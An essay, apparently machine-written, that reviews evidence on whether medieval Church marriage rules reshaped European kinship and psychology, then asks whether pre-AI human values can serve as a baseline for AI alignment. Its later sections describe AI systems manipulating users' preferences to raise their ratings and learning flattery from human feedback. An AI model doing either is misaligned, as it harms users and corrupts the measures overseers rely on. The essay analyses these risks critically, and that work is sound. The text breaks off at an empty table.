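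Fijian villagers do understand intentions. In a later study, they judged failed attempts to harm somebody as somewhat bad. Curtin and colleagues think that people everywhere can infer what others intend, and that institutions affect how often they use this ability in moral judgement. However, the evidence that kinship is the cause is thin. Kinship intensity is a feature of a society, so the 321 participants provide only ten cases to compare. Schooling, courts and city life also vary across those ten societies and could explain some of the pattern.

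### The children of immigrants

To see whether parents pass these habits on, Schulz and colleagues used the European Social Survey to study more than 13,000 people born in Europe to immigrant mothers. They compared only people living in the same country. For example, they would compare two people who grew up in Austria, one with a mother from a country where cousin marriage is common and one with a mother from a country where it is rare.

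People whose mothers came from countries with more intensive kinship scored higher on conformity and lower on independence, trust and expecting fair treatment. A one standard deviation difference in the Kinship Intensity Index predicted a difference of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations in these scores. The results held after controlling for income, education and feelings of discrimination, and when the researchers used the father's country instead.

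The links also held when Schulz and colleagues compared people whose parents came from the same country but who spoke different languages at home, a sign that they belonged to different ethnic groups. The wealth or government of the parents' country therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But with only about 3,000 people in this comparison, the links with trust and fairness were no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

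The estimates for the two Churches are harder to reconcile with the theory. The table shows the change in each answer, in standard deviations, per century that the mother's country spent under each Church.

| Church | Independence | Conformity | Trust | Expecting fair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.024 | −0.029 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Eastern | 0.035 | −0.053 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

Schulz and colleagues expected the Eastern Church to have similar but substantially weaker effects, because its marriage rules were looser. Among these children, the Eastern estimates are larger on three of the four outcomes. The margins of error overlap, so the Eastern effect may not be larger, but these results do not show that it is weaker. They also leave open whether something the two Churches had in common caused the effects.

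Kinship predicts the answers even where neither Church's rules are likely to have mattered much. Among people whose mothers came from countries with less than 120 years of exposure to the marriage rules, the estimates for kinship were about the same size, though less precise. This supports the link between kinship and psychology, but not the Church's part in it. In the full immigrant sample, Schulz and colleagues found that kinship accounted for a substantial part of the Church's apparent effect. The same analysis gave imprecise results for countries and for European regions.

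Enke also studied migrants, and found in the 2018 draft that the children of immigrants from tight-kinship countries trusted people in general less and placed more importance on helping and caring for people close to them. Some habits of trust and loyalty therefore last for at least one generation after a move to a country with different institutions. The children who took on their East German parents' views of the state are a similar case, though they experienced a change of regime instead of country.

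One generation is a small part of the five centuries since 1500, which span about twenty. Suppose immigrants' children keep 70 per cent of the original difference, and each later generation keeps 70 per cent of what is left. Less than 3 per cent would remain after ten generations, and almost nothing after twenty. Even if each generation kept 90 per cent, only about 12 per cent would remain after twenty. If medieval marriage rules still affect how Europeans think, parents alone probably haven't sustained the effect. Families, laws and schools must have kept reinforcing it, and rates of cousin marriage did still differ between European regions in the twentieth century.

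Schulz and colleagues note that the persistence could be cultural or genetic. They favour culture because psychological differences within Europe, even between regions of the same country, line up with fairly recent history. Neither they nor Enke compared immigrants' children with immigrants' grandchildren, which would help show how fast inherited values fade when the institutions behind them are gone.

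## Did the Church's marriage rules cause the difference?

The Church's marriage rules probably loosened family ties in western Europe, but nobody knows by how much, and they may mostly have reinforced an existing pattern. The claim that they changed how Europeans think assumes that the Church weakened kinship and that weaker kinship made people more individualistic and fairer to strangers. Studies of marriage in the United States and Oman support the idea that kinship affects people's lives and attitudes, without comparing countries. Critics have focused on the claim that the medieval Church weakened kinship, which still depends heavily on comparisons between countries. Exposure to the Church could also predict psychology even if kinship played no part, for example if sermons taught people to treat strangers as neighbours.

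### Countries that share an ancestor

Galton's problem is serious here because Spain, Portugal, France and Italy all spent centuries under the Western Church but also inherited their languages and many customs from Rome. Passmore and Watts therefore asked how much of the link between Church exposure and kinship intensity remains after controlling for shared ancestry.

Passmore and Watts used a family tree of languages as a stand-in for the shared history of nations. A computer program had built the tree by comparing words for 40 concepts across about 7,000 languages, and they placed 148 nations on it by their most widely spoken language. An ordinary regression treats Spain's departure from the prediction as unrelated to Portugal's. Their model treats these departures as correlated between nations with closely related languages, so each additional closely related nation adds little information.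 If the departures of four such nations correlate at 0.9, the four provide only as much information about their average as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent cases.

Passmore and Watts first repeated the original analysis and found that each century under the Western Church was associated with a Kinship Intensity Index 0.23 standard deviations lower, almost exactly the figure Schulz and colleagues had reported. When they added the language tree to the model, the figure fell to 0.06, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.10. This is about a quarter of the original effect, though Passmore and Watts describe it as less than half. They also estimate that 91 per cent of the model's remaining variation follows the language tree.

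The rate at which Church exposure lowered kinship intensity matters for the whole theory. Among immigrants' children in Europe, a difference of one standard deviation in kinship intensity went with a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations in answers to questions about trust, conformity and similar topics. At 0.23 standard deviations per century, five centuries of Church exposure would lower kinship intensity by 1.15 standard deviations. That would raise trust by about 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. At 0.06 per century, the same person would move to about the 51st.

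### Does the language tree remove too much?

Henrich (2022), in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, replied that the language tree removes some of the effect it is supposed to isolate. In his example, the Roman Church arrived in Kent, and the English later conquered Wales, Scotland and Ireland, bringing both their language and the Church's rules. The model attributes the loose kinship of these English-speaking nations to shared ancestry, although the Church may have caused it. If so, the estimate of 0.06 is too low.

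This objection is good for the British cases but weaker for southern Europe. Rome had brought Latin to Gaul and Spain before the Church issued most of its bans. If Roman family customs spread with the language, controlling for the language tree removes a rival cause there rather than part of the Church's effect. In that case the original estimate is too high, and the true figure might well lie between the two estimates.

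Henrich also doubts that language trees can reconstruct marriage customs. Researchers had used such a tree to argue that early speakers of Indo-European languages were monogamous. When Étienne Fortier-Dubois applied the same method to religion and slavery, it placed Christian societies thousands of years before Jesus and reconstructed ancient Greece and Rome as having no slaves. The method relies on societies inheriting most of their customs from parent societies, so it fails when a custom spreads quickly between neighbours, as Christianity did.

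On the other hand, the safeguards Henrich cites are not strong. He points out that Schulz and colleagues compared countries within the same continent and used Conley standard errors, which widen the margins of error when nearby or culturally similar countries resemble each other. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) tested these methods on simulated data for 236 nations, in which neighbours resembled each other but the two variables had no causal connection. A sound method should find a false link in about 5 per cent of such data sets. When the resemblance between neighbours was strong, ordinary regression found one in up to 77 per cent. Adding continent variables cut this to 35 per cent, and Conley standard errors left it above 40.

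In a further simulation, nations resembled each other because they had related languages. Ordinary regression produced false links in up to 36 per cent of the data sets, and neither continent variables nor Conley errors helped much. A model that allowed for linguistic relatedness, like the one Passmore and Watts used, eliminated the false links. But because the simulation assumed that the resemblance came from linguistic relatedness, it cannot be used to answer Henrich's point about customs that spread by conquest or conversion.

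Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed 12 published correlations between national outcomes, and half became compatible with no association. They reanalysed only the simplest version of each result, so they do not claim to have refuted the original studies. The association between the Church and kinship barely remained after a similar test, with an interval around 0.06 that almost touches zero.

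Henrich's best answer is that critics chose his weakest evidence. In his book, he warned readers not to infer causes from comparisons of countries, and he regards the comparison of European regions as perhaps the best test of the theory. Galton's problem affects that comparison too, because neighbouring regions also resemble each other. Fenggang Yang of Purdue University, in a commentary in the same symposium as Henrich's reply, judged from the book's graphs that without Turkey, cousin marriage would no longer be linked to trust in strangers and would be less strongly linked to independence.

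### Did the Church lead or follow?

Even a firm association would leave the order of events open. Passmore and Watts set out four alternatives to the claim that the Church's rules changed kinship:

- loose kinship led the Church to adopt its rules
- the rules and the kinship system changed each other
- some other factor, such as a shared cultural inheritance, produced both
- all of these influenced one another

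They think the last is closest to the truth. They take reverse causation seriously partly because of how Schulz and colleagues measured Church exposure across countries. According to Passmore and Watts, a country's years of exposure count only from when a Christian ruler put the marriage rules into effect. Suppose two kings convert in the year 700. One king's subjects seldom marry their cousins, so he enforces the ban on cousin marriage at once. The other depends on powerful clans and waits until 1000. By 1500 the first country has 800 years of exposure and the second has 500. The first also has looser kinship, although the ban changed nothing there. The comparison of European regions avoids this particular problem because it uses the distance to a bishop's seat.

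Henrich answers that he never proposed a one-way process. On his account, the Church started the process, and markets, towns and voluntary associations loosened kinship further once they had appeared. To show that religion can lead such changes, he points to the Mormons. Joseph Smith introduced marriage to several wives in the 1840s after announcing a revelation, and the practice spread among his followers but not among neighbouring settlers. This shows that a religious leader can change how people marry, but not that medieval bishops, who had less control over scattered villages, did so.

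Words for relatives are more direct evidence. Before Christianity, according to Henrich, European languages distinguished types of uncle and cousin, as many languages of clan societies do. Many later lost these distinctions. Globally, each century under the Church lowers the probability that a people's language distinguishes cousins through a parent's brother from cousins through a parent's sister, or makes a similar distinction, by 7 to 9 percentage points. English also replaced its old words for relatives by marriage with terms such as "sister-in-law", which refers to Church law. That law counted a wife's sister as a sister, so a man could not marry her. The German dialects made the same change, except for Yiddish, which German Jews spoke.

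Yiddish is a clever test because its speakers lived in the same towns as their Christian neighbours but outside the Church's authority. If towns or markets had changed the German words, Yiddish should probably have changed too. But Jews and Christians seldom married each other, so a new custom among Christians might not have spread to Yiddish speakers, whatever its cause. A change in words also doesn't show that families lived differently, since a family could adopt the Church's word for a sister-in-law and still depend on her brothers at harvest.

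Christian missions in Africa provide a test of the whole chain from Church to kinship to psychology. Henrich cites James Fenske's finding that people near historical missions are less likely to have several wives today, apparently for reasons other than schooling. He also cites a 2019 study in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which Augustin Bergeron compared people from the same ethnic group who lived in the same city but came from villages at different distances from an abandoned mission. Those from villages near a mission had looser kinship and a different moral psychology. Henrich finds the case against reverse causation persuasive.

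This is better evidence than a comparison of nations, since everyone in the study now lives in one place. But colonial missionaries had resources that a seventh-century bishop lacked. They brought clinics, schools and a connection to the colonial state, and they preached to the people whose morality Bergeron measured. The missions may therefore have changed moral psychology through something other than kinship.

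### Families far from Baghdad and Xi'an

le Bris and Gay (2023), in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, propose that western Europe had loose kinship because it lay far from the places where tight kinship began. They take this from the French historian and anthropologist Emmanuel Todd, who holds that the small nuclear family, which many hunter-gatherers still have, is the oldest form. People in a few centres then invented more complex families. In the stem family, the eldest son stays with his parents after marriage. In the communitarian family, all the sons stay. In the final stage, they must also marry relatives. Each form spread outwards by imitation and migration, much as writing did, and the edges of the continent kept the old form longest. On this view the Church wrote down what western Europeans were already doing.

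To test the idea, le Bris and Gay measured how far each country's capital is from the centres where farming began, where they assume new family forms also arose. For Europe and Asia, they averaged the distances to Baghdad and Xi'an. They then adjusted for migration since 1500. Venezuela's score, for example, is 31 per cent its own distance and 53 per cent Spain's, with other ancestral countries making up the rest. They compared only countries on the same continent and controlled for ruggedness, farmland and latitude. The table gives the change in the Kinship Intensity Index, in standard deviations.

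| Countries | Distance alone, per 1,000 km | Church alone, per century | Distance, allowing for Church | Church, allowing for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World (147) | −0.33 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Africa, Europe and Asia (118) | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| Europe and Asia (74) | −0.62 | −0.07 | −0.66 | 0.02 |

A country 3,000 kilometres further from the centres has a kinship score about one standard deviation lower, and the Church's contribution nearly disappears once the model includes distance. Without distance in the model, the estimate for the Church is half the one that Passmore and Watts reproduced, apparently because this comparison is made within continents. In the same comparison, each century of exposure to the Church is associated with a cousin-marriage rate about 14 per cent lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

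Distance from Baghdad also predicts kinship where the Western Church had almost no presence, which the Church's rules cannot explain. But this result is weaker than le Bris and Gay make it sound, because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The measure is also crude, because it does not record when any family form reached a place, and closeness to Baghdad is correlated with many other things, including early states and long contact with the Islamic world.

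The results for 68 regions of France, Italy, Spain and Turkey support the Church explanation more than le Bris and Gay suggest. Years of Church exposure no longer predict cousin marriage once the model includes distance from the centres. But regions that belonged to Charlemagne's empire still had about 39 per cent less cousin marriage than other regions of the same country, and a region 1,000 kilometres further from the centres had about 37 per cent less. Schulz and colleagues regard the empire as a main promoter of the marriage rules, so the lower rate in its former regions looks like an effect of the Church, or at least of rulers who enforced its policy.

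On psychology, le Bris and Gay accept much of the 2019 study, including the association between kinship intensity and psychological traits. Of ten national measures, distance and Church exposure each predict eight when used alone. When the two are used together, Church exposure predicts six and distance four. Among people of European descent in the European survey, Church exposure is clearly the better predictor. Among immigrants' children, distance better predicts conformity, trust and expecting fair treatment. Le Bris and Gay conclude that the Church may also have reinforced traits already present in Europe.

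Their account could also explain why only the Western Church adopted such strict rules, a question Schulz and colleagues leave open. If western Europeans already lived in small families, a ban on cousin marriage would have met less resistance there than in Syria or Egypt. But if the rules only confirmed local custom, we would not expect centuries of repetition, exceptions and disputes.

### Names on Roman tombstones

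Whether the Church changed European marriage customs or followed existing ones depends heavily on how Europeans married before Christianity, and the two sides sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Ancient DNA suggests that women in early European farming communities often moved away to marry. Le Bris and Gay infer that cousin marriage was limited and kinship therefore loose. Henrich counts the same practice as a sign of intensive kinship, along with descent through men and men having several wives. Both readings are defensible, because a people can avoid cousin marriage and still live in male-line clans, as the Avars did.

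Henrich also disputes the evidence that Romans avoided marrying cousins. Shaw and Saller had counted couples on Roman tombstones who shared a family name, and considered the numbers low. A woman shares her family name with only one of the four kinds of first cousin, the children of her father's brother. Henrich therefore subtracted the matches he thought were coincidence and multiplied the rest by four. He assumed that 90 per cent of matches were coincidence where Shaw and Saller had noted that a name was common, perhaps because people had adopted the name of an emperor, and 10 per cent elsewhere. His estimates of the share of marriages between cousins include 28.8 per cent in northern Italy, 25 per cent in Spain, 72 per cent in Noricum (roughly modern Austria) and 2.8 per cent among foot soldiers in North Africa.

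The 72 per cent figure for Noricum implies that about 20 per cent of couples shared a name, since 0.20 × 0.9 × 4 is 0.72. If Henrich had treated 90 per cent of those matches as coincidence instead of 10 per cent, the result would have been 0.20 × 0.1 × 4, or 8 per cent. The estimate is weak evidence because changing one assumption can move it that far. Henrich says that he could improve it with the actual frequencies of the names. He considers multiplying by four conservative, because outside the Islamic world marriage to the child of a father's sister or a mother's brother is much more common than marriage to the child of a father's brother or a mother's sister. The genomes from southern Germany, a neighbouring region, date from a few centuries later and include no couples as close as second cousins, which is evidence against a high rate of cousin marriage.

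### Wealth, farming and irrigation

Rich countries tend to have loose kinship and trusting citizens, and growing markets weaken kin ties today, so wealth might explain both. Henrich argues that wealth cannot explain how the process began. In the early Middle Ages, China and the Islamic world were richer and more urban than western Europe, yet kinship loosened in Europe first.

This is a good argument against wealth as the original cause if kinship was tight in early medieval Europe and loosened before towns grew, but neither is certain. Wealth and good government could also be results of loose kinship. Schulz (2022), in *Kin Networks and Institutional Development*, finds that ethnic groups with weak ancestral kin networks had more democratic traditions, and that their countries have higher democracy scores today. Controlling for wealth or government may therefore remove part of the effect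 of kinship, but without those controls researchers may attribute the effects of wealth to kinship.

East Asia is hard to explain with a theory in which change takes centuries. Yang notes that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China adopted most of the same marriage practices in modern times, with or without Christianity, and that their economies grew at almost the same time. In Europe, the theory requires a long sequence in which marriage rules changed psychology, which then led to new institutions. Countries that copy institutions may be able to skip steps that the first ones had to go through, but then the order of events in Europe is not evidence that each step was necessary.

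Farming is another possible cause. Dense populations compete for land, and a family that holds land jointly may defend it better than a couple can. Irrigation also requires many people to dig and clear channels at fixed times, and relatives are the obvious people to ask. Le Bris and Gay controlled for irrigation potential, rainfall, temperature and the land's suitability for oats and rye in their comparison of 68 regions. Both distance and membership of Charlemagne's empire still predicted cousin marriage, so irrigation does not seem to explain the pattern in those four countries. The comparison did not include China, India or Egypt, where irrigation might matter most.

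How long a people has farmed is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Countries where farming began earlier have tighter kinship, and when le Bris and Gay included both the date of farming and distance from the centres in one model, the date usually predicted kinship better within continents. They cannot fully separate the two, since farming reached places near the centres earlier. But once they controlled for distance, the date of farming predicted none of the psychological measures. Ecology may therefore help explain why some societies developed clans, but not much about how their descendants think.

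### When American states banned cousin marriage

A sudden ban on cousin marriage is closer to an experiment, because researchers can compare the same kinds of family before and after. According to Duke University's *Arkadev Ghosh Looks at the Economic Benefits of Interpersonal Relations*, 32 American states passed such bans, starting in 1858. Ghosh, Hwang and Squires used them to study what happens when kinship ties weaken in *Economic Consequences of Kinship* (2023).

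They had to work out which families married cousins, since marriage records seldom say. Like Henrich with the tombstones, they used shared surnames, but they had millions of marriage records, so they could compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance. If 2 per cent of brides and 2 per cent of grooms in a county are called Baker, random matching would make both partners Bakers in 0.04 per cent of marriages. If the actual figure is 0.5 per cent, most of the Bakers who married each other were probably relatives. Repeating this for each surname shows which families favoured cousin marriage.

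Ghosh and colleagues then followed these families through the censuses from 1850 to 1940. They compared families with high rates of cousin marriage to other families, before and after a ban. In an invented example, 20 per cent of the first group lived in towns before a ban and 35 per cent some decades later, while the second group went from 25 to 32 per cent. Because the second group also became more urban, the estimated effect of the ban is the difference between a rise of 15 points and a rise of 7, which is 8 points. This method fails if the gap between the two groups would have changed without the ban, which researchers can partly check by looking at the years before it.

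After the bans, people from families with high rates of cousin marriage moved off farms and into towns. Ghosh and colleagues found that they gradually moved into better-paid work and spread across a wider range of places and occupations. More of them also ended up in institutions for the old, the sick or the destitute, which suggests that relatives were looking after them less, as a theory of kinship as insurance would predict.

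Better health might explain some of the gains, since the children of cousins are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Hwang, Jakob and Squires (2025), in *Health Effects of Cousin Marriage*, compared the children of married American first cousins with the children of those cousins' siblings, and found that the married cousins' children lived shorter lives. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless attribute the economic changes to dispersed family ties, not genetics.

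The American bans support the idea that a marriage rule, by itself, can loosen kinship and change how people live, since no missionaries or new creeds arrived with them. But the outcomes measured were where people lived, what work they did and who cared for them. The census did not measure whether people trusted strangers or would lie in court for a friend. A man who leaves his cousins' farm for a job in Chicago may come to treat strangers as fairly as relatives, or he may still rely on family and lodge with an uncle there. The setting also differs from medieval Europe, because nineteenth-century Americans had railways, cheap land and growing cities to move to, and most of them already lived in small families.

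### Marrying out in Oman

A study from Oman fills part of this gap by measuring attitudes. For *Escaping Patriarchy* (2026), Al-Shafaee, Field and colleagues surveyed women aged 25 to 50 in eight villages in 2007 and 2009, and analysed the answers of 1,538 of them. More than a third of marriages in Oman are between first cousins. Women who marry a cousin probably differ from those who do not, for instance because conservative parents prefer cousins, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading.

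The researchers instead used chance differences in how many slightly older male cousins a woman has. A woman with more of them has more potential husbands within the family. Allowing for the number of equivalent female cousins, each extra male cousin of suitable age made her 5 percentage points less likely to marry someone other than a first cousin. Male cousins of other ages made no such difference, which suggests that the effect comes from the supply of husbands and not from growing up in a large family.

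Marrying a non-cousin greatly reduced how often a woman saw her parents and in-laws, and raised her score on an index of support for equality between men and women by 0.7 standard deviations. Her views changed most on how capable women are as political leaders and in business. Schooling cannot account for these more egalitarian views, because women who married non-cousins were 20 percentage points less likely to finish secondary school, and 20 points more likely to marry as children. Al-Shafaee and colleagues think a woman who marries a cousin hears the same opinions from both sides of the family and risks offending everybody at once if she disagrees.

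The number of male cousins is an instrument, like Enke's trade routes, and a small side effect could distort the estimate substantially. Each extra male cousin changes the chance of marrying out by only 0.05, so an effect of 0.7 means attitudes differ by about 0.035 standard deviations per cousin. If each male cousin also affected a girl's views in some other way by even 0.01 standard deviations, the estimate would be off by 0.2. The researchers looked for such effects, including differences in upbringing before marriage, and found evidence against them.

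The theory that kinship shapes moral psychology predicts changes in both views about women and fairness to strangers, but one could change without the other. A woman might come to think that women make good politicians without trusting a shopkeeper from another town any more than before. *Strong-ties and weak-ties rationalities*, an experiment with 1,291 people in China, India, Taiwan and the United States, found that people endorse the values of close-knit or loose-knit societies more when researchers prompt them to think in the matching way. People may therefore hold both sets of values, and marrying out might change which set a woman uses more than which ones she holds. A woman in Oman who marries out also still lives in a society of large families. Her answers show what happens when one person's ties loosen while everybody else's remain tight, whereas Henrich's argument is about what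 happened when a whole continent's clans dissolved.

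## Can values from before AI count as uninfluenced?

People's values have never been free of influence, but the values they held before AI may still make a useful baseline. A baseline only needs to be independent of the AI system that developers judge against it. Markets and families shaped earlier values, but not to make an AI system look successful. Developers still have to pick a date for the baseline, and records of what people valued then cover some societies much better than others.

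### Why start from earlier values?

An AI system that can change what people want can satisfy them by giving them what they already want or by making them want something easier to supply. If developers score the system by user satisfaction, the score does not show which method it used.

Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example of this with Bob, a user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates conspiracy material at −100 at first and at +100 after he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows it to him three times, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that maximises his ratings will convert him. If the system instead scores all three rounds by his original preferences, converting him totals −300, so it leaves him alone.

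Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and the system can change them irreversibly. If the changed person would give higher average ratings than the unchanged person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change. They think some current training methods carry a similar risk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's finished answers, which resembles scoring a whole conversation by the preferences people have when it ends. Under that rule, the system gains from converting Bob even in a single round, because only the converted Bob does the scoring.

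The reason for using a pre-AI baseline is therefore that a system should not be able to shape the values used to judge it. A dated record is also practical because anyone can look it up and the system cannot quietly alter it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that human values define one fixed target, but proposes treating alignment as relative to a stated target, so that people can in principle test it. The answers to a specific, dated survey would be such a target.

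Researchers already use surveys in this way. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a test of whether telling a model which country a user comes from moves its answers towards those that people there gave to the World Values Survey. The researchers put 101 questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. They used survey answers from 2017 to 2022 because these were the most recent. The answers are also among the last that people gave before chatbots became common, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

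Those answers do not predate AI, however, because recommender systems were already choosing what billions of people saw. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what the algorithm showed people changed the emotions they expressed. They also cite a study from before the 2018 American election, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised. A developer who wanted values that no algorithm had influenced would have to go back to the 1990s or earlier.

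### The objection from history

Going back that far would not escape influence either. The objection to a pre-AI baseline has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Values are a legitimate baseline only if no outside influence has shaped them.
2. Markets, kinship rules and other institutions shaped people's values at every date before AI.
3. Therefore, no date before AI provides a legitimate baseline.

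The conclusion follows from the premises. Most of the doubts about the causal evidence don't undermine the claim about institutions, because it requires only that some institutions changed some values. Markets and the medieval Church may each have changed people less than some researchers claim, but studies with much better evidence of causation found that land titles in Buenos Aires and share trading in Britain changed people's opinions. East Germans also kept views they had acquired under communism. Even if markets and the Church had no effect, children would still learn values from parents, teachers and neighbours.

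The weak evidence matters more for the proposal to correct a baseline by subtracting the influence. To remove the Church's effect from a European's answers about trust, a researcher would need to know whether five centuries of marriage rules moved a typical person to the 55th percentile or the 51st. The researcher would also need to know what Europeans would have valued without those rules. If the alternative was loyalty to a clan, the corrected values would still come from an institution.

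The premise about legitimacy is much weaker. Nobody has ever held values free of outside influence, so the premise rules out present and future values along with past ones. It therefore gives no reason to prefer values that an AI system has shaped over values from before. Courts apply a more sensible standard to jurors. They accept a juror whose parents, religion and career affect how she judges people, but remove her if the defendant has paid her. Likewise, a baseline for an AI system should consist of values that the system did not influence.

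Developers can also use values from before AI as a baseline for detecting change, even if those values would make a poor alignment target (the values a system is built to serve). A doctor who prescribes a drug that can cause weight gain weighs the patient first. That weight reflects years of meals and office work and may not be healthy, but it lets the doctor see whether the patient gains weight on the drug, and the doctor does not try to return the patient to that exact weight.

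### A village that starts to buy its food

Suppose a farming community bought 7 per cent of its calories in 1985 and 70 per cent in 2025. In the second project by Henrich and colleagues, each point of market integration went with a rise of 0.17 points in dictator game offers. If that link is causal, the rise of 63 points in purchased calories raises offers by 63 × 0.17 = 10.7 points. If people gave 27 per cent of the stake in 1985, the prediction for the later dates is:

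| Year | Calories bought | Average gift to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 7% | 27% |
| 2005 | 35% | 32% |
| 2025 | 70% | 38% |

Suppose a developer builds an assistant that advises villagers on how to divide a profit with an outsider. If the developer takes 1985 as the baseline, the villagers of 2025 have drifted towards giving too much, and if the baseline is 2025, the villagers of 1985 gave too little. Neither baseline is uninfluenced. In 1985 the villagers lived among relatives and had little practice with outsiders, which is also an influence. A date when they bought no food would be no better, since the Hadza buy none and their gifts still seem to reflect customs of camp life.

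Choosing a date is therefore partly choosing between moralities. A universalist will probably prefer 2025 and say that isolation had held the village back, while a particularist may prefer 1985 and say that money has weakened people's loyalty to their families. Each can say that the values at the other's date were distorted, and the calorie figures do not settle who is right.

The prediction is also uncertain. Given the margin of error around 0.17, the rise could be anywhere from 6 to 15 points, and no study followed a village through such a change. If fair-minded communities trade more, rather than trade making communities fairer, this village might have given 27 per cent at all three dates, and the developer's choice of date would make no difference for this value. The date matters only to the extent that values changed, so weak evidence that markets change values makes the objection less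 important in practice.

### When the baseline gets old

Using a baseline as a target is also a problem because people keep changing after the chosen date. Tomašev and colleagues model this with simulated people who each have a personal AI assistant. Each person's values move towards whatever their circumstances reward, but the assistant also pulls them towards its record of their past values, which it keeps updating.

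If circumstances change at a steady speed, people trail behind by a constant distance:

lag = speed of change × (a + u) / (u × w)

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, u is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly people adapt on their own. In the basic settings, u is 0.1 and w is 0.05. Without the assistant's pull, people are 0.1 / 0.005 = 20 steps of change behind. They are 40 steps behind with a pull of 0.1 and 120 steps behind with a pull of 0.5.

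A fixed pre-AI target corresponds to an assistant that never updates its record. Suppose circumstances change once and then stay the same. A person whose assistant updates eventually adapts completely, but with a fixed assistant and a pull of 0.1, the person moves only a third of the way to the new values. At that point the assistant's pull equals the pull of the new circumstances (0.1 × 1/3 = 0.05 × 2/3). If trade came to reward gifts of 38 per cent in the village, someone whose assistant stayed fixed on 27 would settle at about 31.

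This result is about equations, not people, and it assumes that every environment has a best set of values. Tomašev and colleagues say they intend no ethical claim by this. Circumstances can reward bad conduct, as they did in the laboratory market where traders cancelled vaccine donations because someone else would have done so anyway, so a fixed record of people's earlier values might be worth having. Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive assistant whose influence weakens when a person's values are far from those their circumstances reward. But this would first require knowing which values those are and whether people should adopt them, which the choice of baseline was meant to settle.

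Old preferences can also be a poor guide for a single person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. He formed those preferences without knowing what the life would be like, and no AI system had corrupted them.

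### Does a value's origin discredit it?

Genealogical debunking arguments rely on the idea that learning where a belief came from can take away the reason to hold it. Suppose a man believes that his town has the purest water in the country, then learns that he got the idea from a bottling company's advertisement. The company would have run the advertisement whether or not the claim was true, so his belief is no evidence about the water. He now has a reason to test the water, but concluding from the belief's origin that it is false would be a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

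The same argument applies to the belief that strangers deserve a fair share. If people hold it because fair dealing is profitable in a market, they would hold it whether or not strangers deserve one. But dense family networks reward loyalty to relatives in the same way, whether or not relatives deserve special treatment. The argument weakens both beliefs, so it cannot show whether the village's values were better in 1985 or 2025. It also leaves people without an obvious next step, because they cannot test a moral belief the way the man can have his water tested in a laboratory. They can check it only against their other moral beliefs, which have histories too.

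Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make this kind of argument against aligning AI to aggregated human preferences. Citing Henrich's work, they argue that evolution and culture shaped human values for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, not for large technological societies. They propose that a system should instead aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that no user's values should override this floor. Above it, the system may adapt to local language, conventions and legitimate differences in values.

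The argument from origins is weak, because the same pressures presumably shaped people's regard for honesty too. The argument from consequences is stronger. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to reward answers that agree with them, so systems trained on their reactions learn to flatter. People rewarded flattery long before AI, so a pre-AI baseline that recorded only their reactions would also favor flattery.

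However, the floor that Kazeev and Phan propose also has a history. They value the rule of law because it applies the same rules to everyone, and they want AI systems to refuse to help with bribes and favouritism even where most people regard these as ordinary ways to get things done. The passenger's dilemma tests whether people think rules should apply equally to friends and strangers, and people in countries with tighter kinship are more likely to side with the friend. Kazeev and Phan reply that researchers can measure how predictably a country applies its rules, whatever people there think of them. That measurement is useful, but it does not show whether a witness owes more to the court or to a friend. To defend their floor, Kazeev and Phan have to show that societies with impartial rules do better by standards that both sides accept.

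A different worry about origins is that some preferences are adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman whose parents were always going to choose her husband may say that she doesn't want to choose for herself. If she says so only because she has never had the option, a system that serves this preference helps keep the option unavailable to her.

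But adapting to circumstances does not always discredit a preference, as Donald Bruckner argued in his 2009 paper *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*. Someone who loses a leg and comes to prefer swimming to running has adapted, and an assistant that treated running as her real wish would serve her badly. The two cases probably differ in whether the preference would survive a real chance to choose otherwise. The swimmer might keep swimming if she could run again, and the woman might or might not let her parents choose. A value's origin is therefore a reason to test it, and one way is Bowles's test of whether conduct lasts after an institution has gone.

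### Uninfluenced by the system itself

The simplest way to repair the argument for a baseline is to replace "uninfluenced" with "uninfluenced by the system being aligned". Carroll and colleagues define influence this way in their 2024 paper, where a system influences a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Markets, families and schools can then go on shaping people, and developers are responsible only for what their own system adds.

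Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tried to measure such a difference. To do so, they had to define how people's preferences would shift naturally. Their ideal was a user who could see all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. No such user exists, so they approximated natural shifts with a recommender that picks content at random.

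They then trained two recommenders on simulated users. One maximised engagement, meaning how much users valued the content they chose, judged by their preferences at the time. The other was also rewarded for content users would have valued under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender. The table gives the total value of the content users chose, judged by each set of preferences.

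| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
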